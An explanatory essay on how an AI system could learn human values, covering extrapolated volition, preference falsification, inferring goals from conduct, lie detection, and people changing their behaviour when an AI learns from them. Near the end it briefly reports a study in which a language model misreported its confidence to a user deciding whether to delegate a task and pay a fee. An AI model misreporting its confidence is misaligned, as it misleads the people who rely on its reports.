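Correcting people's mistakes about how to achieve their goals is the least controversial way to depart from what they say they want. Correction is harder when the goals themselves depend on mistakes. One of Wei Dai's readers mentioned a man whose whole identity rested on a delusion, and thought there was no single correct way to work out what he would want without it. More facts would not settle every conflict either. Irene could know everything about boats and prime numbers and still be torn between her work and her brother.

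Some writers therefore propose extrapolation, or working out what someone would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He proposed it in 2004 as the first task for an extremely powerful AI, which would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act where the resulting wishes agreed. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 per cent.

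Yudkowsky wanted the AI to start from a detailed model of each mind. In principle, the AI would predict what a person would believe if she had new knowledge, a year to think, and another fifty years to grow up. He called the result unpredictable, or high in "spread", if it depended on small accidents, and "muddled" if it contradicted itself. He also classified results by their distance from the person's present views. Irene might readily agree with a short-distance conclusion once somebody explained it, but she would need years of education and argument to accept a medium-distance one, and she would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

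The proposal handles Irene's wish for status well. Before the AI asks what she would want, it asks which of her desires she would want it to take into account. If she would rather be without her vanity, the AI doesn't count it.

Yudkowsky didn't think people should treat each other this way. He thought a helpful friend should extrapolate only as far as the other person would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of running others' lives for their own good. The same limit seems sensible for a system that is only spending $300,000. He intended the procedure mainly as a way to find out what humanity would want in its place, and he wrote that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

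### Growing up together

The condition about growing up together is most relevant to values people acquire for advantage. Yudkowsky included it because people live among others, and a prediction of what Irene would become alone in a padded cell wouldn't be about her. He also hoped it would bring in the social forces that make people kinder.

But people who grow up together reward one another for holding some values and not others. Irene came to love number theory this way, and the same thing would keep happening to the imagined Irene. Extrapolation might even make it worse. Changing one's values brings more advantage when others can see the change, and people who knew more and thought faster would presumably read each other better. They would also notice sooner which values were rewarded. Some would become kinder because kindness won trust, and others might become hard bargainers, like those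 who wasted much of the money they were supposed to divide.

Yudkowsky allows the procedure to leave out social forces that aren't worth extrapolating, such as a search for the most appealing trashy television. He leaves the judgement of which forces those are to people's own wishes. But competition for approval has already shaped their present wishes, and their extrapolated wishes depend on which forces the procedure includes. He saw that this could be circular. His answer was to improve the procedure using the judgement people would make if they knew more and thought faster, and to repeat this until the answers stop changing. He admitted that different starting points might lead to different final answers.

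It might also help that the AI acts only where people agree. If competition pulled them in many directions, their wishes would vary widely, and the AI would leave their options open. But competition can also lead all the imagined people to love whatever the others admire. Their wishes would then agree almost perfectly, and the AI would have no way to tell this from agreement on something good.

Perhaps the imagined people wouldn't need to compete, since the procedure could give all of them enough to live on and protect them from one another. That would remove many of the reasons for threats and hard bargaining. It would do less to prevent competition for status, since nobody can have status unless others have less of it. Imagining each person growing up alone would hardly solve the problem. Irene might then never have heard of prime numbers, and though she wouldn't want status, she probably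 wouldn't care about fairness or friendship either.

### Whether anything lies beneath a person's company

All this suggests looking for what Irene wants apart from other people's influence, and there is a good case for trying. Much of what people say in public about their values serves to avoid conflict or to please someone with power over them. They may hide their real wishes so habitually that they can't say which restaurant they'd prefer, even though they will enjoy one much more than another. Official values also change much faster over the centuries than human nature does.

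Shared values can lose all their content. Suppose that every member of a committee wants only what the committee wants. Each can truthfully report this, and someone who collected all the reports would learn nothing about what to do. Someone has to want something, such as a warm room or an interesting problem, for reasons of their own. A value learner that studied only laws, creeds and codes of conduct would find mostly rules that let people with different wants live together, so it would do better to study individual people and what they want.

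The opposing view is that people have no layer of values beneath the ones they picked up from others. Pretending to share a group's values is hard and often fails, so from early childhood people come to actually share them. If we took away everything Irene picked up from others, she would still have hunger and curiosity, but hardly any opinions. Even when people go away by themselves to work out what they truly value, they imagine how their friends and parents would react, and this affects the answer.

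This is probably true of most values most of the time, but there are exceptions. Around 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote a long argument against punishing men for having sex with men, then a hanging offence in England. He had little to gain by holding this view and didn't dare publish the argument. He seems to have reached the view because he couldn't reconcile the punishment with his other principles. Some people mind such inconsistencies much more than others, and their values can move away from those of everyone around them.

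A middle course would be to ask what Irene would value in many different kinds of company. She loves number theory only because of a competition at fifteen, but in nearly any circle she might have come to love making difficult things that work, such as proofs or boats. The system could treat this more general love as hers and the rest as accident. But in Wei Dai's model, only the hidden part's values stay the same in every kind of company, so a search for what Irene would want among any friends would find only health, sex, status and power.

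### Doubts about an ideal self

A more basic difficulty with asking what an improved Irene would want is that people have no utility function to hold fixed while we improve them. If she were a machine with such a function stored in its memory, we could give her more knowledge, leave the function alone, see what she did, and check afterwards that nobody had altered it. But she has a tangle of loves, habits and principles, which extrapolation is supposed to turn into something definite. If we define her values as whatever the procedure produces, we can't object that it changed them. Yet brainwashing her would also produce something definite, and it clearly would change her values.

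The order in which Irene learned things might also matter. Suppose one imagined version of her spends ten years in a monastery and then ten in politics, and another does the reverse. They could end up with the same information and still want different things, because the first ten years shaped how each responded to the next ten. Neither could point to a mistake the other had made.

Irene could choose the procedure herself, but she may be as torn about procedures as she is about mathematics and boats. Asking which one she would choose after ideal reflection doesn't help, because we were trying to find out what counts as ideal reflection. Nor is it enough that the improved Irene approves of the procedure that made her, since a graduate of Karl's school might approve of the school too.

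An improved Irene might also be too strange to take advice from. After a thousand years of study, she might insist that the money should go towards something the present Irene can't understand and finds faintly repellent. The present Irene would agree if she went through the same thousand years, but that doesn't obviously give her a reason to agree now. Yudkowsky similarly thought that if people's distant selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today could follow, this might be a reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to make anyone eat more of them.

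Extrapolation can still rule out many bad purchases, because nearly every version of Irene would object if the system lost the money or spent it on a problem that somebody had already solved. It may not be enough to choose between the remaining purchases. In that case, there may be no fact yet about which one she really wants, and her choice would partly settle it. The system could tell her how she came to love number theory and why she stopped going to the boatyard, and then let her decide. She might keep the obscure problem and start spending her summers with her brother.

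## What conduct and speech can reveal

Even if Ruth's AI system has decided which values to serve in each case, it still has to find out whether she is lying, is deceiving herself, or has really changed. It could look at what she does in secret, what she gives up in public, how she behaves in new company, whether she shows signs of lying, and what she was like before college.

| Test | A liar | A self-deceiver | Someone who has really changed |
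|---|---|---|---|
| Secret choice | Follows the values she hides | Follows the values she professes only while that is cheap | Follows her new values |
| Public sacrifice | Makes it if the reputation is worth more | Makes it if the reputation is worth more | Makes it if she cares enough |
| New audience | Soon says something else | Gradually and sincerely changes her mind | Keeps her new values, at least for a while |
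| Signs of lying | May show some | Shows none | Shows none |
| History | May include candid remarks to old friends | Includes deeds that don't match her words | Shows that her values changed, and roughly when |

A public sacrifice is good evidence only if it exceeds the value of the reputation it earns. If Ruth values her classmates' complete trust at $200, giving $50 in front of them proves little, but giving $500 makes both lying and self-deception unlikely. The system would have to know about the $200, though, and few people could put a dollar value on their friends' trust. A secret choice avoids this problem because it earns no reputation.

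### A seller with no rival to impress

Nora, one of the two sellers of spring water, gained by coming to love selling because Walter saw what she wanted and brought less. Suppose that Walter now closes his spring for a month and will never learn what she does in his absence. If she brings q, the price is 1 − q. A Nora who wants only profit therefore chooses q to maximise:

q × (1 − q)

She brings 1/2 and earns 1/4. A Nora who also gets t from each unit she sells maximises:

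q × (1 − q) + t × q

Her best amount is (1 + t)/2. With t = 1/4, she brings 5/8 and earns 15/64, or about 0.234.

Before Walter left, a pretender who wanted to keep him fooled would have brought 1/2 every morning, as the sincere Nora did. Once Nora is alone, the two can be told apart, because the pretender still brings 1/2 while the sincere Nora brings 5/8.

It may not expose her if she suspects a test. Bringing 5/8 for one day would cost her 1/64 of profit, or about 0.016. Fooling Walter earns her 1/8 a day instead of 1/9, a gain of about 0.014. So she gains by faking a one-day test if that keeps Walter fooled for two more days. After faking a thirty-day test, she would need another 34 days of his trust to make up the loss. A long test is therefore better than a short one, and a test she doesn't know about is better still.

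A self-deceiver is harder to catch, because she is trying to convince herself as well as others. If Nora likes to think of herself as a woman who lives for her work, she may well bring 5/8 on the first morning. By the third week she may be finding reasons to bring less, such as that the cart needs a new wheel or that smaller loads are easier on the horse. Alexander's theory predicts this pattern, since it allows for small private sacrifices. Here too, the test has to last a long time or involve high stakes.

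### When many people are pretending

A change of company can also expose a liar, since she may no longer gain by pretending. When many people have been pretending to one another, the exposure can be very sudden. The economist Timur Kuran, who introduced the term preference falsification, explains how this happens in Mounk's interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*. One of his examples is a Jew in Spain five hundred years ago who pretends to be a Christian for fear of the Inquisition. Kuran thinks that people dislike pretending and would stop if it were safe. But they differ in courage, and speaking out is safer when others do it too, so many wait for others to speak first.

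Suppose ten students at Ruth's college secretly agree with her father. One will say so whatever happens, another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on. When the first student makes a remark at dinner, the other nine end up speaking too. Now suppose the student who needed to hear one person needs to hear two instead. The first student will speak alone, and the other nine will go on praising the unions. An investigator who relied on public statements would count ten dissenters in the first case and one in the second, although the students want the same things in both.

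Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise everybody. A few weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution. For a value learner, this means that a sudden change in what people say may be the end of a pretence rather than a change in their values.

Such a change also makes people's accounts of the past less reliable. Those who were content under the old regime now have a reason to say that they always opposed it. A diary from the time is therefore better evidence than a memory, especially if the writer expected nobody to read it. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran adds that pretence can eventually produce sincere support. If parents never criticise an institution in public, their children may grow up without hearing the case against it and come to support it sincerely.

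### Counting the pretenders

Investigators can estimate how many people are lying without identifying any of them, usually with a list experiment. *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022), on a London School of Economics blog, describes one about the invasion of Ukraine. Participants saw four items: monthly payments to poor families, legal same-sex marriage, state measures to prevent abortion, and the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine. They said only how many they supported, so nobody could tell whether a particular person supported the war.

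A comparison group in such an experiment sees the same list without the sensitive item. If this group supports 1.4 items on average and the group with the longer list supports 2.0, the difference is 0.6, so about 60 per cent support the war. Someone who supports all four items still reveals that she supports the war, so it helps to include items that few people support together, such as same-sex marriage and measures against abortion.

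*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared 264 list experiments with direct questions on the same subjects. In 21 studies where researchers expected people to exaggerate their support for an authoritarian government, direct questions gave a figure about 14 percentage points higher on average than the lists did. In 19 studies of vote buying, they gave a figure about 8 points lower. For racial and religious prejudice and prejudice against gay people, Blair and colleagues found no clear difference, which surprised them. Perhaps people admit to these prejudices more readily than researchers suppose, or perhaps the lists don't make them feel safe enough to be honest.

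The gap can be much larger than the average. In an online survey in China in June 2020, 94 per cent of respondents said when asked directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership. A list experiment put his support at 65 to 70 per cent, and some people may have been too worried about surveillance to answer even that honestly.

This method is of little use for Ruth herself, because it estimates only what share of a group holds a view. It is also imprecise. According to *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 people is more accurate than a direct question only if lying distorts the direct answers by more than 5.6 percentage points. At a college with 250 students, the margin of error could easily be more than 20 points either way.

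Another limit of list experiments is that they can detect only lies. A self-deceiver counts the strike fund among the things she supports, and so does someone who has really changed. Blair and colleagues accept that a person may shade her answers to please herself, but they think their theory probably covers only attitudes that people can report. This limit can be useful, because a list experiment can show that lying doesn't explain a change. In one Russian survey, people who read an unflattering account of the president's popularity expressed less support for him, and a list experiment found no sign that they were pretending. Their real opinions seem to have changed to match what they thought other people believed.

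The calculation assumes that each person has one true attitude, which she either reports or hides. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* gives an example where this seems doubtful. In 1950, 36 per cent of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. When a question about American journalists in the Soviet Union came first, 73 per cent agreed. Some of these people probably had no settled view to hide until they formed one in response to the question.

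### What the choice of a load cannot show

Suppose Nora passes the long secret test by bringing 5/8 every day for a month. She isn't pretending. But a woman who had loved selling water since she was six would also bring 5/8, and would bring 1/2 when Walter came back, as Nora does. The two women would make the same choice in any other market too. Their conduct now cannot show whether the love of selling water came from childhood or from its effect on Walter.

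If an old ledger shows that Nora brought 1/2 during an earlier month when Walter was away, she has probably changed, but the ledger would not show why. She might have learned to love the work from an aunt, and Walter's retreat might have been luck. To find out, an investigator would need to know whether she would have changed if Walter had been unable to notice. The best evidence might come from other sellers, if they tend to develop this love only when their rivals are observant. That pattern would make a strategic origin more likely in Nora's case but would not prove it.

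Conduct may not even show that she loves selling. Suppose that Nora wants only profit but wrongly believes that the price will be 1.25 − q. She then maximises:

q × (1.25 − q)

Her best amount is again 5/8, because q × (1.25 − q) equals q × (1 − q) + q/4, which is what the Nora who loves selling maximises. The same is true when Walter is in the market. Recording more loads therefore won't help an investigator tell an overestimate of 1/4 in the price from a love of selling worth 1/4 per unit.

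An obvious way to tell the two Noras apart is to let her see the takings. The mistaken Nora expects a price of 5/8 and gets 3/8, so she should soon cut her load to 1/2. Another way is to have a buyer offer her a fixed price of 0.30 a unit for water that costs 0.40 a unit to deliver. The mistaken Nora can see from the contract that she would lose money, so she will refuse. The Nora who loves selling also loses 0.10 on each unit, but she values the sale itself at 0.25, so she accepts.

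Both tests assume that Nora reasons well about everything except the original price. If she blames every bad day on the weather, she will keep bringing 5/8 after a year of low prices, and the investigator may conclude that she loves her work. To infer what she wants from her conduct, he has to assume something about how she makes mistakes.

### A theorem about goals and mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann 2017, published in 2018) turns this difficulty into a theorem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann call whatever turns a person's goals into conduct her planner. It includes all her habits, biases and blunders:

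conduct = planner(goals)

They suppose that an observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing. They prove that any goals whatever still fit her conduct, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the goals and produce that conduct regardless. All the following accounts fit everything Nora does:

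| Nora's goals | How she pursues them |
|---|---|
| Profit, and selling for its own sake | Perfectly |
| Profit | Well, except that she overestimates the price |
| None | She has a fixed habit of doing exactly what Nora does |
| To do exactly what Nora does | Perfectly |
| To lose money and sell as little as possible | As badly as she can, always picking the option she likes least |

All five accounts predict the same loads, but a helper who wants to serve Nora would act differently depending on which one he believed. He might find her more customers if he believed the first, or teach her about prices if he believed the second, and he would ruin her business if he believed the last. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* also distinguishes between ascribing goals to someone to predict her behaviour and ascribing them in order to satisfy them. An account that is good enough for prediction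 may be useless for helping her.

The last three accounts look absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd theories by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether simplicity would pick out the right account. They measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a short instruction to run a program for Nora's goals and planner turns it into a program for her conduct, so no account of her can be much shorter than the shortest program for her conduct. The account in which she has only a habit consists of that shortest program and a short note that her goals are empty, so it is about as simple as any account can be.

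The same method cannot reliably tell Nora's goals from their exact opposite. A programmer can turn the first account in the table into the last just by putting one minus sign in front of the goals and another in front of the planner. The two versions differ in length by only a few characters, and which one is shorter may depend on the programming language.

It is less certain that the sensible account is *more* complicated than the absurd ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture. They argue that a sensible account has to describe many biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and thousands of years of philosophy have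 produced no simple rule.

These arguments show that the sensible account is long, but not that a much shorter one exists. Perhaps people really do have something like goals and biases in their heads, and the shortest program for their conduct would have to include them. A similar argument would also seem to show that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, since a physicist could write the whole history of the universe into its starting conditions and leave the laws empty. Few people accept that conclusion. This seems a fair objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out the account in which Nora wants to lose money.

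Ordinary people rule her out at once. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Almost everyone agrees, for example, that it is a mistake to pay more for a bottle of wine because of your social security number, but not because you like the wine. A value learner needs its designers to supply such assumptions, because it cannot get them from observation alone.

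### Watching someone who is still learning

So far, Nora has known what she likes, but people often have to find out. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer about a person's preferences while that person is still learning them. Their example is a service that recommends films to a customer who tries many genres before deciding that he likes thrillers best. The service can track what he watches but not how much he enjoys it.

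Suppose only that his average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. The service can then find his favourite simply by guessing that he likes best whatever he watched last. If each film is worth between 0 and 1 to him, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the limit on his own total loss. But the service cannot learn how much he likes anything else. If he watches a thriller every night, he may hate all other films or enjoy them just as much, and the service will need to know which when it runs out of thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem.

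The service can learn more if the customer keeps making mistakes of a regular kind. In the model that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, he chooses better options more often, and a number β measures how reliably he does so. Once his own estimates have settled down, his choices reveal how far apart any two options are:

value of A − value of B = (1/β) × ln(how often he picks A ÷ how often he picks B)

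Suppose Nora, alone in the market again, chooses among carts that hold 1/2, 5/8 and 3/4, and in a hundred days she takes the middle cart 50 times and each of the others 25 times. The middle cart is then worth about 0.69/β more to her than either of the others. If β is 44, the gap is about 0.016, which is what a love of 1/4 per unit would produce. With the same β, if she cared only about profit, she would take the smallest cart about 64 times, the middle one 32 times and the largest 4 times.

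Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that under these conditions the observer's average error shrinks towards zero once the learner has tried every option. The observer can recover the values only up to an added constant, since adding 10 to the value of every option would change none of the learner's choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also conjecture, but have not proved, a similar guarantee for matching how the learner divides her choices among the options.

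This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because the formula for mistakes is the kind of assumption the theorem requires. The observer needs to know β, and the learner's estimates have to approach the truth. The second condition excludes the Nora who never corrects her mistake about the price, whose choices among the carts would match those of the Nora who loves selling.

The model also assumes that the learner's true values stay the same while she discovers them. A man who discovers that he has always liked thrillers may watch the same films in the same order as one who comes to like them because his friends do. If the AI system applied this model to Ruth's years at Bennington, it would conclude that she had always cared about the miners and took three years to realize it.

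### Training a machine to recognise insincerity

Speech might reveal some of what conduct doesn't. Armstrong noticed that people can often tell when someone claims a value he plainly doesn't hold, because the speaker hesitates or grimaces. This is puzzling if conduct cannot settle what anyone values, since the liar need not fear that anyone will check. In his 2018 blog post *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong suggests that people have a mental model of their own values and that these values feel like facts to them, so lying about them produces the same signs as lying about anything else.

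He therefore proposes training an AI to detect lies about facts, where we can check the answers, and then giving it a large collection of statements about values. It would learn which statements people mean. This requires the normative assumption that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

Results from existing lie detectors suggest that lies about values would be hard to detect in practice. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) note that people who rely on intuition do no better than chance, and they test a language model on opinions, memories and plans instead. Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018) asked participants to write true or false accounts of their weekend plans for *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*. A program sorted more than 80 per cent of the accounts correctly, but only 63 per cent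 in a new sample. Accuracy fell that far even though the subject stayed the same, so it could fall further if the program were applied to moral convictions instead of weekend plans.

Using a detector that is 63 per cent accurate would do a good deal of harm. If 20 students in a hundred are lying about their politics, and the detector is right about 63 per cent of the liars and 63 per cent of the others, it will flag about 13 liars and 30 honest students. Current AI models are far more capable than the ones in these studies and may do much better, at least with people who don't know that a machine is learning from what they say.

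Even a perfect lie detector would miss people who are sincerely wrong about their own values. One of Armstrong's readers objected that when he had seen people claim values they obviously lacked, most of them were not lying. They believed they were kind or loved animals, and did not notice how often they acted otherwise. The detector would pass all of them, and an AI that learned from its results would accept their flattering self-descriptions as true.

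People can also be wrong about their values when they have no motive to flatter themselves. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* argues that we hold beliefs about what we value and revise them in light of evidence. Someone who tries escamoles in Mexico may decide that she likes them, change her mind when she hears that they are ant larvae, and then decide on reflection that her disgust is only a reflex. These conflicting judgments can hardly all be right, even though she is honest throughout.

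The Ruth who has really changed would also pass, and rightly. But the detector couldn't reveal why she changed, because she doesn't know why and so has nothing to hide.

More precise questions would help a little. Another reader pointed out that we learn almost nothing from "I value animals", but would learn more if the speaker claimed to value them above economic growth. The AI system might similarly ask Ruth whether she would rather see the miners win their strike or keep her place on the committee, but if she had deceived herself, she would still choose the miners and believe her answer.

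The detector would probably be better used for questions of fact, where its training applies directly. The system could ask Ruth whether she has ever sent the miners money without telling anyone, and how much. If she says she sent them $500 last winter and isn't lying, she has described a secret, expensive choice that a liar or a self-deceiver would be unlikely to make.

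## People who know that an AI is learning from them

A secret gift to the miners is good evidence about Ruth because it earns her nothing from anyone. It is weaker evidence if she knows that an AI system is learning from her and will spend her inheritance accordingly, because she might send the $500 mainly to influence the system.

### Refusing money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse offers below about 30 per cent of the total.

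*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the game to test whether people act differently when an AI is learning from them. Each of its five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants responded to offers from other people and from an AI. Some knew that their choices would train an AI to make offers, and the rest heard nothing about training. In all five experiments, those who knew rejected unfair offers more often, whether or not they could benefit from the AI later.

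An earlier paper by the same team, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes two experiments of this kind in detail. Each participant responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted anything below $4 as unfair. People in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI would learn from their choice. Some expected to face this AI in a later session, and others knew that only other people would face it. Both kinds of trainer refused more unfair offers than people who weren't training an AI. The test statistics imply gaps of roughly these sizes, in standard deviations:

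| Experiment | Who would face the AI | People training it | People not training it | Gap in refusals of unfair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The participant | 110 | 103 | 0.36 |
| Second | The participant | 127 | 101 | 0.62 |
| Second | Only other people | 107 | 101 | 0.69 |

The two training groups in the second experiment did not differ significantly. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI also made no clear difference.

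However, refusing an offer cost participants very little. Only one of the 24 rounds counted, and they received 5 per cent of what they had earned in it, so turning down $3 meant a 1 in 24 chance of losing 15 cents, or about 0.6 cents on average. People accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so they might refuse fewer of them to train an AI if they stood to lose more. Only the training groups saw the picture of the webcam, which may also have made them feel watched.

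Refusing a low offer can make sense if it teaches the AI to offer more next time. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, reversed this incentive in three further experiments. The AI would now learn how to respond to offers, and participants would make offers to it in a later session. Someone who accepted $2 would both get the money and teach the AI to accept low offers from her. Participants who were training the AI still refused unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on working out what will benefit them.

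Kool had already made a similar suggestion to WashU about the 2024 experiments, in which the researchers hadn't asked people for their reasons. He thought the situation might simply have brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers.

### A habit or a new value

After the 2024 experiments, Treiman and colleagues invited participants to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their responses this time. Those who had trained an AI before still behaved as they had during training, which the researchers call a habit.

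These people may have refused low offers in the second session out of habit rather than because they had come to care more about fairness. The session repeated the same task, and someone who has just refused a series of $2 offers may refuse the next one without much thought. If their values had changed, they should also offer more when they propose a split, or share more in a different game. A habit is a weaker effect than any of the changes that might explain Ruth's opinions, because it needn't involve a view about fairness.

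People's dealings with machines can affect how they treat one another even without any training. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes earlier experiments in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm were then less willing to punish an unfair human. Those experiments had no comparison group that dealt with a fair algorithm, so the effect might come from dealing with any machine. Either way, a value learner can't restore people's ordinary behaviour just by announcing that it has stopped learning.

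### Listeners who train their recommendations

People who use recommendation services have more to gain by influencing an AI, because they depend on it every day. Suppose Irene, the number theorist, comes across a cat video that would give her 3 units of enjoyment. She believes that her next ten recommendations will be cat videos worth 1 unit each if she watches it, or a mixture worth 2 units each if she skips it.

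watch: 3 + 10 × 1 = 13

skip: 0 + 10 × 2 = 20

So she skips the cat video. If she planned to watch only two more videos, watching it would bring her 5 and skipping it 4, so she would watch. She likes cat videos equally in both cases, but a service that took her choices at face value would conclude that she dislikes them in the first case and likes them in the second.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people act strategically when an algorithm is learning from them. In their model, a naive user does whatever is best at the moment, while a strategic user also considers how the algorithm will respond. A strategic user's behaviour should therefore change with her beliefs about the algorithm and with how long she expects to use it.

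Researchers recruited 750 people to use a music player for two five-minute sessions and analysed the results of 657. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others thought the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, some people heard that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, some heard the same about listening time, and some heard nothing. The player actually chose songs at random throughout, so the choice of music could not explain differences in behaviour between the groups.

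People told about likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people told about listening time. Those who expected recommendations also behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure. Participants might have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but they also changed behaviour that the instructions hadn't mentioned, as CloudResearch, the company through which they were recruited, points out in its post *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*.

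Much of this behavior helps the algorithm. Someone who presses "like" more often because the algorithm counts likes makes her tastes easier to find. But some people hide their tastes. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants reported trying to influence recommendations on real platforms, and some said they ignore things they like to avoid being shown too many of them. Others use private browsing or keep separate accounts for different moods.

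In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) also found such behaviour in a large online survey and modelled it as a two-stage game. The service first commits to a rule for turning choices into recommendations. New users then choose what to watch or hear, knowing that the service will infer their tastes from their choices. In the model, users exaggerate whatever sets them apart from people with other tastes, and this particularly affects minorities.

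A simplified example shows why. Suppose one listener in ten is a folk lover who plays folk songs and chart hits equally often, and everyone else plays hits nine times out of ten. The service assumes that a new listener's first three choices reflect her tastes. If she plays two folk songs and a hit, it calculates a 61 per cent chance that she is a folk lover. If she plays three folk songs, the chance rises to 93 per cent. A folk lover may therefore avoid a hit she would have enjoyed. Most other listeners can play what they like, because the service expects them to like hits anyway.

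People also have to influence these services despite their own lapses in self-control. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a person who decides rationally whether to start watching something but impulsively how long to continue, and a service that aims to keep her watching for as long as possible. Suppose a tempting video holds her for 30 minutes and a worthwhile one, which she always accepts, for 10. The service gets more viewing time by offering the worthwhile one only if she refuses the tempting one more than two thirds of the time. With each refusal she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so she will refuse that often only if she looks far enough ahead. Otherwise, her behaviour ends up advancing the service's goal.

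### Lying to one's own agent

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) proves that it can be a mistake for a person to tell the truth even to a machine that works only for her, when that machine deals with other people's machines.

One of their examples closely resembles the market for spring water. Suppose it now costs Nora and Walter 1/2 to deliver each unit of water, and the price is still 1 minus the total amount they bring. Each has a learning agent that chooses the daily load. The owners tell their agents what delivery costs, and the agents learn by minimising regret, which means that in the long run each earns at least about as much as it would have earned by bringing any one fixed amount every day. Kolumbus and Nisan rely on an earlier proof that in such a market the average loads settle where neither agent could gain by changing its own. If Nora declares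 a cost of x1 and Walter declares x2, the loads are:

Nora's load = (1 + x2 − 2 × x1)/3

Walter's load = (1 + x1 − 2 × x2)/3

| Nora declares | Walter declares | Nora's load | Walter's load | Nora really earns | Walter really earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Nora gains from understating her cost because Walter's agent learns to bring less, which is also why she gained from loving her work. If both owners lie as well as they can, they each declare 2/5 and earn less than if both had been honest.

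Declaring 3/8 makes Nora's agent behave as if every sale were worth an extra 1/8, but Nora doesn't have to change what she wants. Walter's agent doesn't need to read anyone's values either, because it responds only to the loads.

The lie becomes dangerous if the agent uses it for other decisions. Suppose a buyer offers Nora a fixed price of 0.45 a unit. Her agent believes this will earn her 0.075 a unit and accepts, but she loses 0.05 a unit. An AI system that learned about Nora from her instructions to the agent would make the same mistake.

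Lying has different results in other games. In a variant of matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, each player can gain by lying if the other is honest. If both lie as well as they can, they get what they would have got by being honest. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, lying leaves both players better off, and one of them gets nearly 3 instead of 2. In the original water market, where delivery cost nothing, neither seller could have gained by lying, because the model doesn't allow sellers to declare a cost below zero.

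In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, people who bid for themselves do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan report from a companion paper that when learning agents do the bidding, users instead gain by misstating the item's value to their own agents. In an ordinary auction, where the winner pays her own bid, users do better to tell their agents the truth.

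These theorems concern fairly simple learning algorithms, whereas firms can now have language models negotiate for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures how well such agents bargain over supply contracts, but it keeps the agents' goals fixed, so it doesn't test what happens when a firm misstates its goals. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models often fail to use what they know about the other side's wishes to get something in return, and that the first concrete figures mentioned strongly influence the outcome. This suggests that lying to a language-model agent might help for a simpler reason. A house buyer who falsely told her agent that she couldn't pay more than $16,000 might get a better price just because the agent opened with a lower figure.

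Agents can mislead their users too. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language model reported its confidence to a user, who then decided whether to give it a task and pay a fee. The model misreported its confidence, though less than the theory predicts, partly because it underestimated how willing the user was to delegate. When the user was certain to accept a report of high confidence, the model estimated the chance of acceptance at 68 per cent on average.

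### What a value learner could do about it

The simplest response is to hide the learning, but then people cannot consent to it. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) notes that privacy rules increasingly require organisations to disclose AI training and ask for permission. Hiding it also fails with people who suspect it, and those who find out may withdraw. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes research on whether people become less willing to share their work online when it is used to train AI, and says the findings raise questions about the future supply of good training data.

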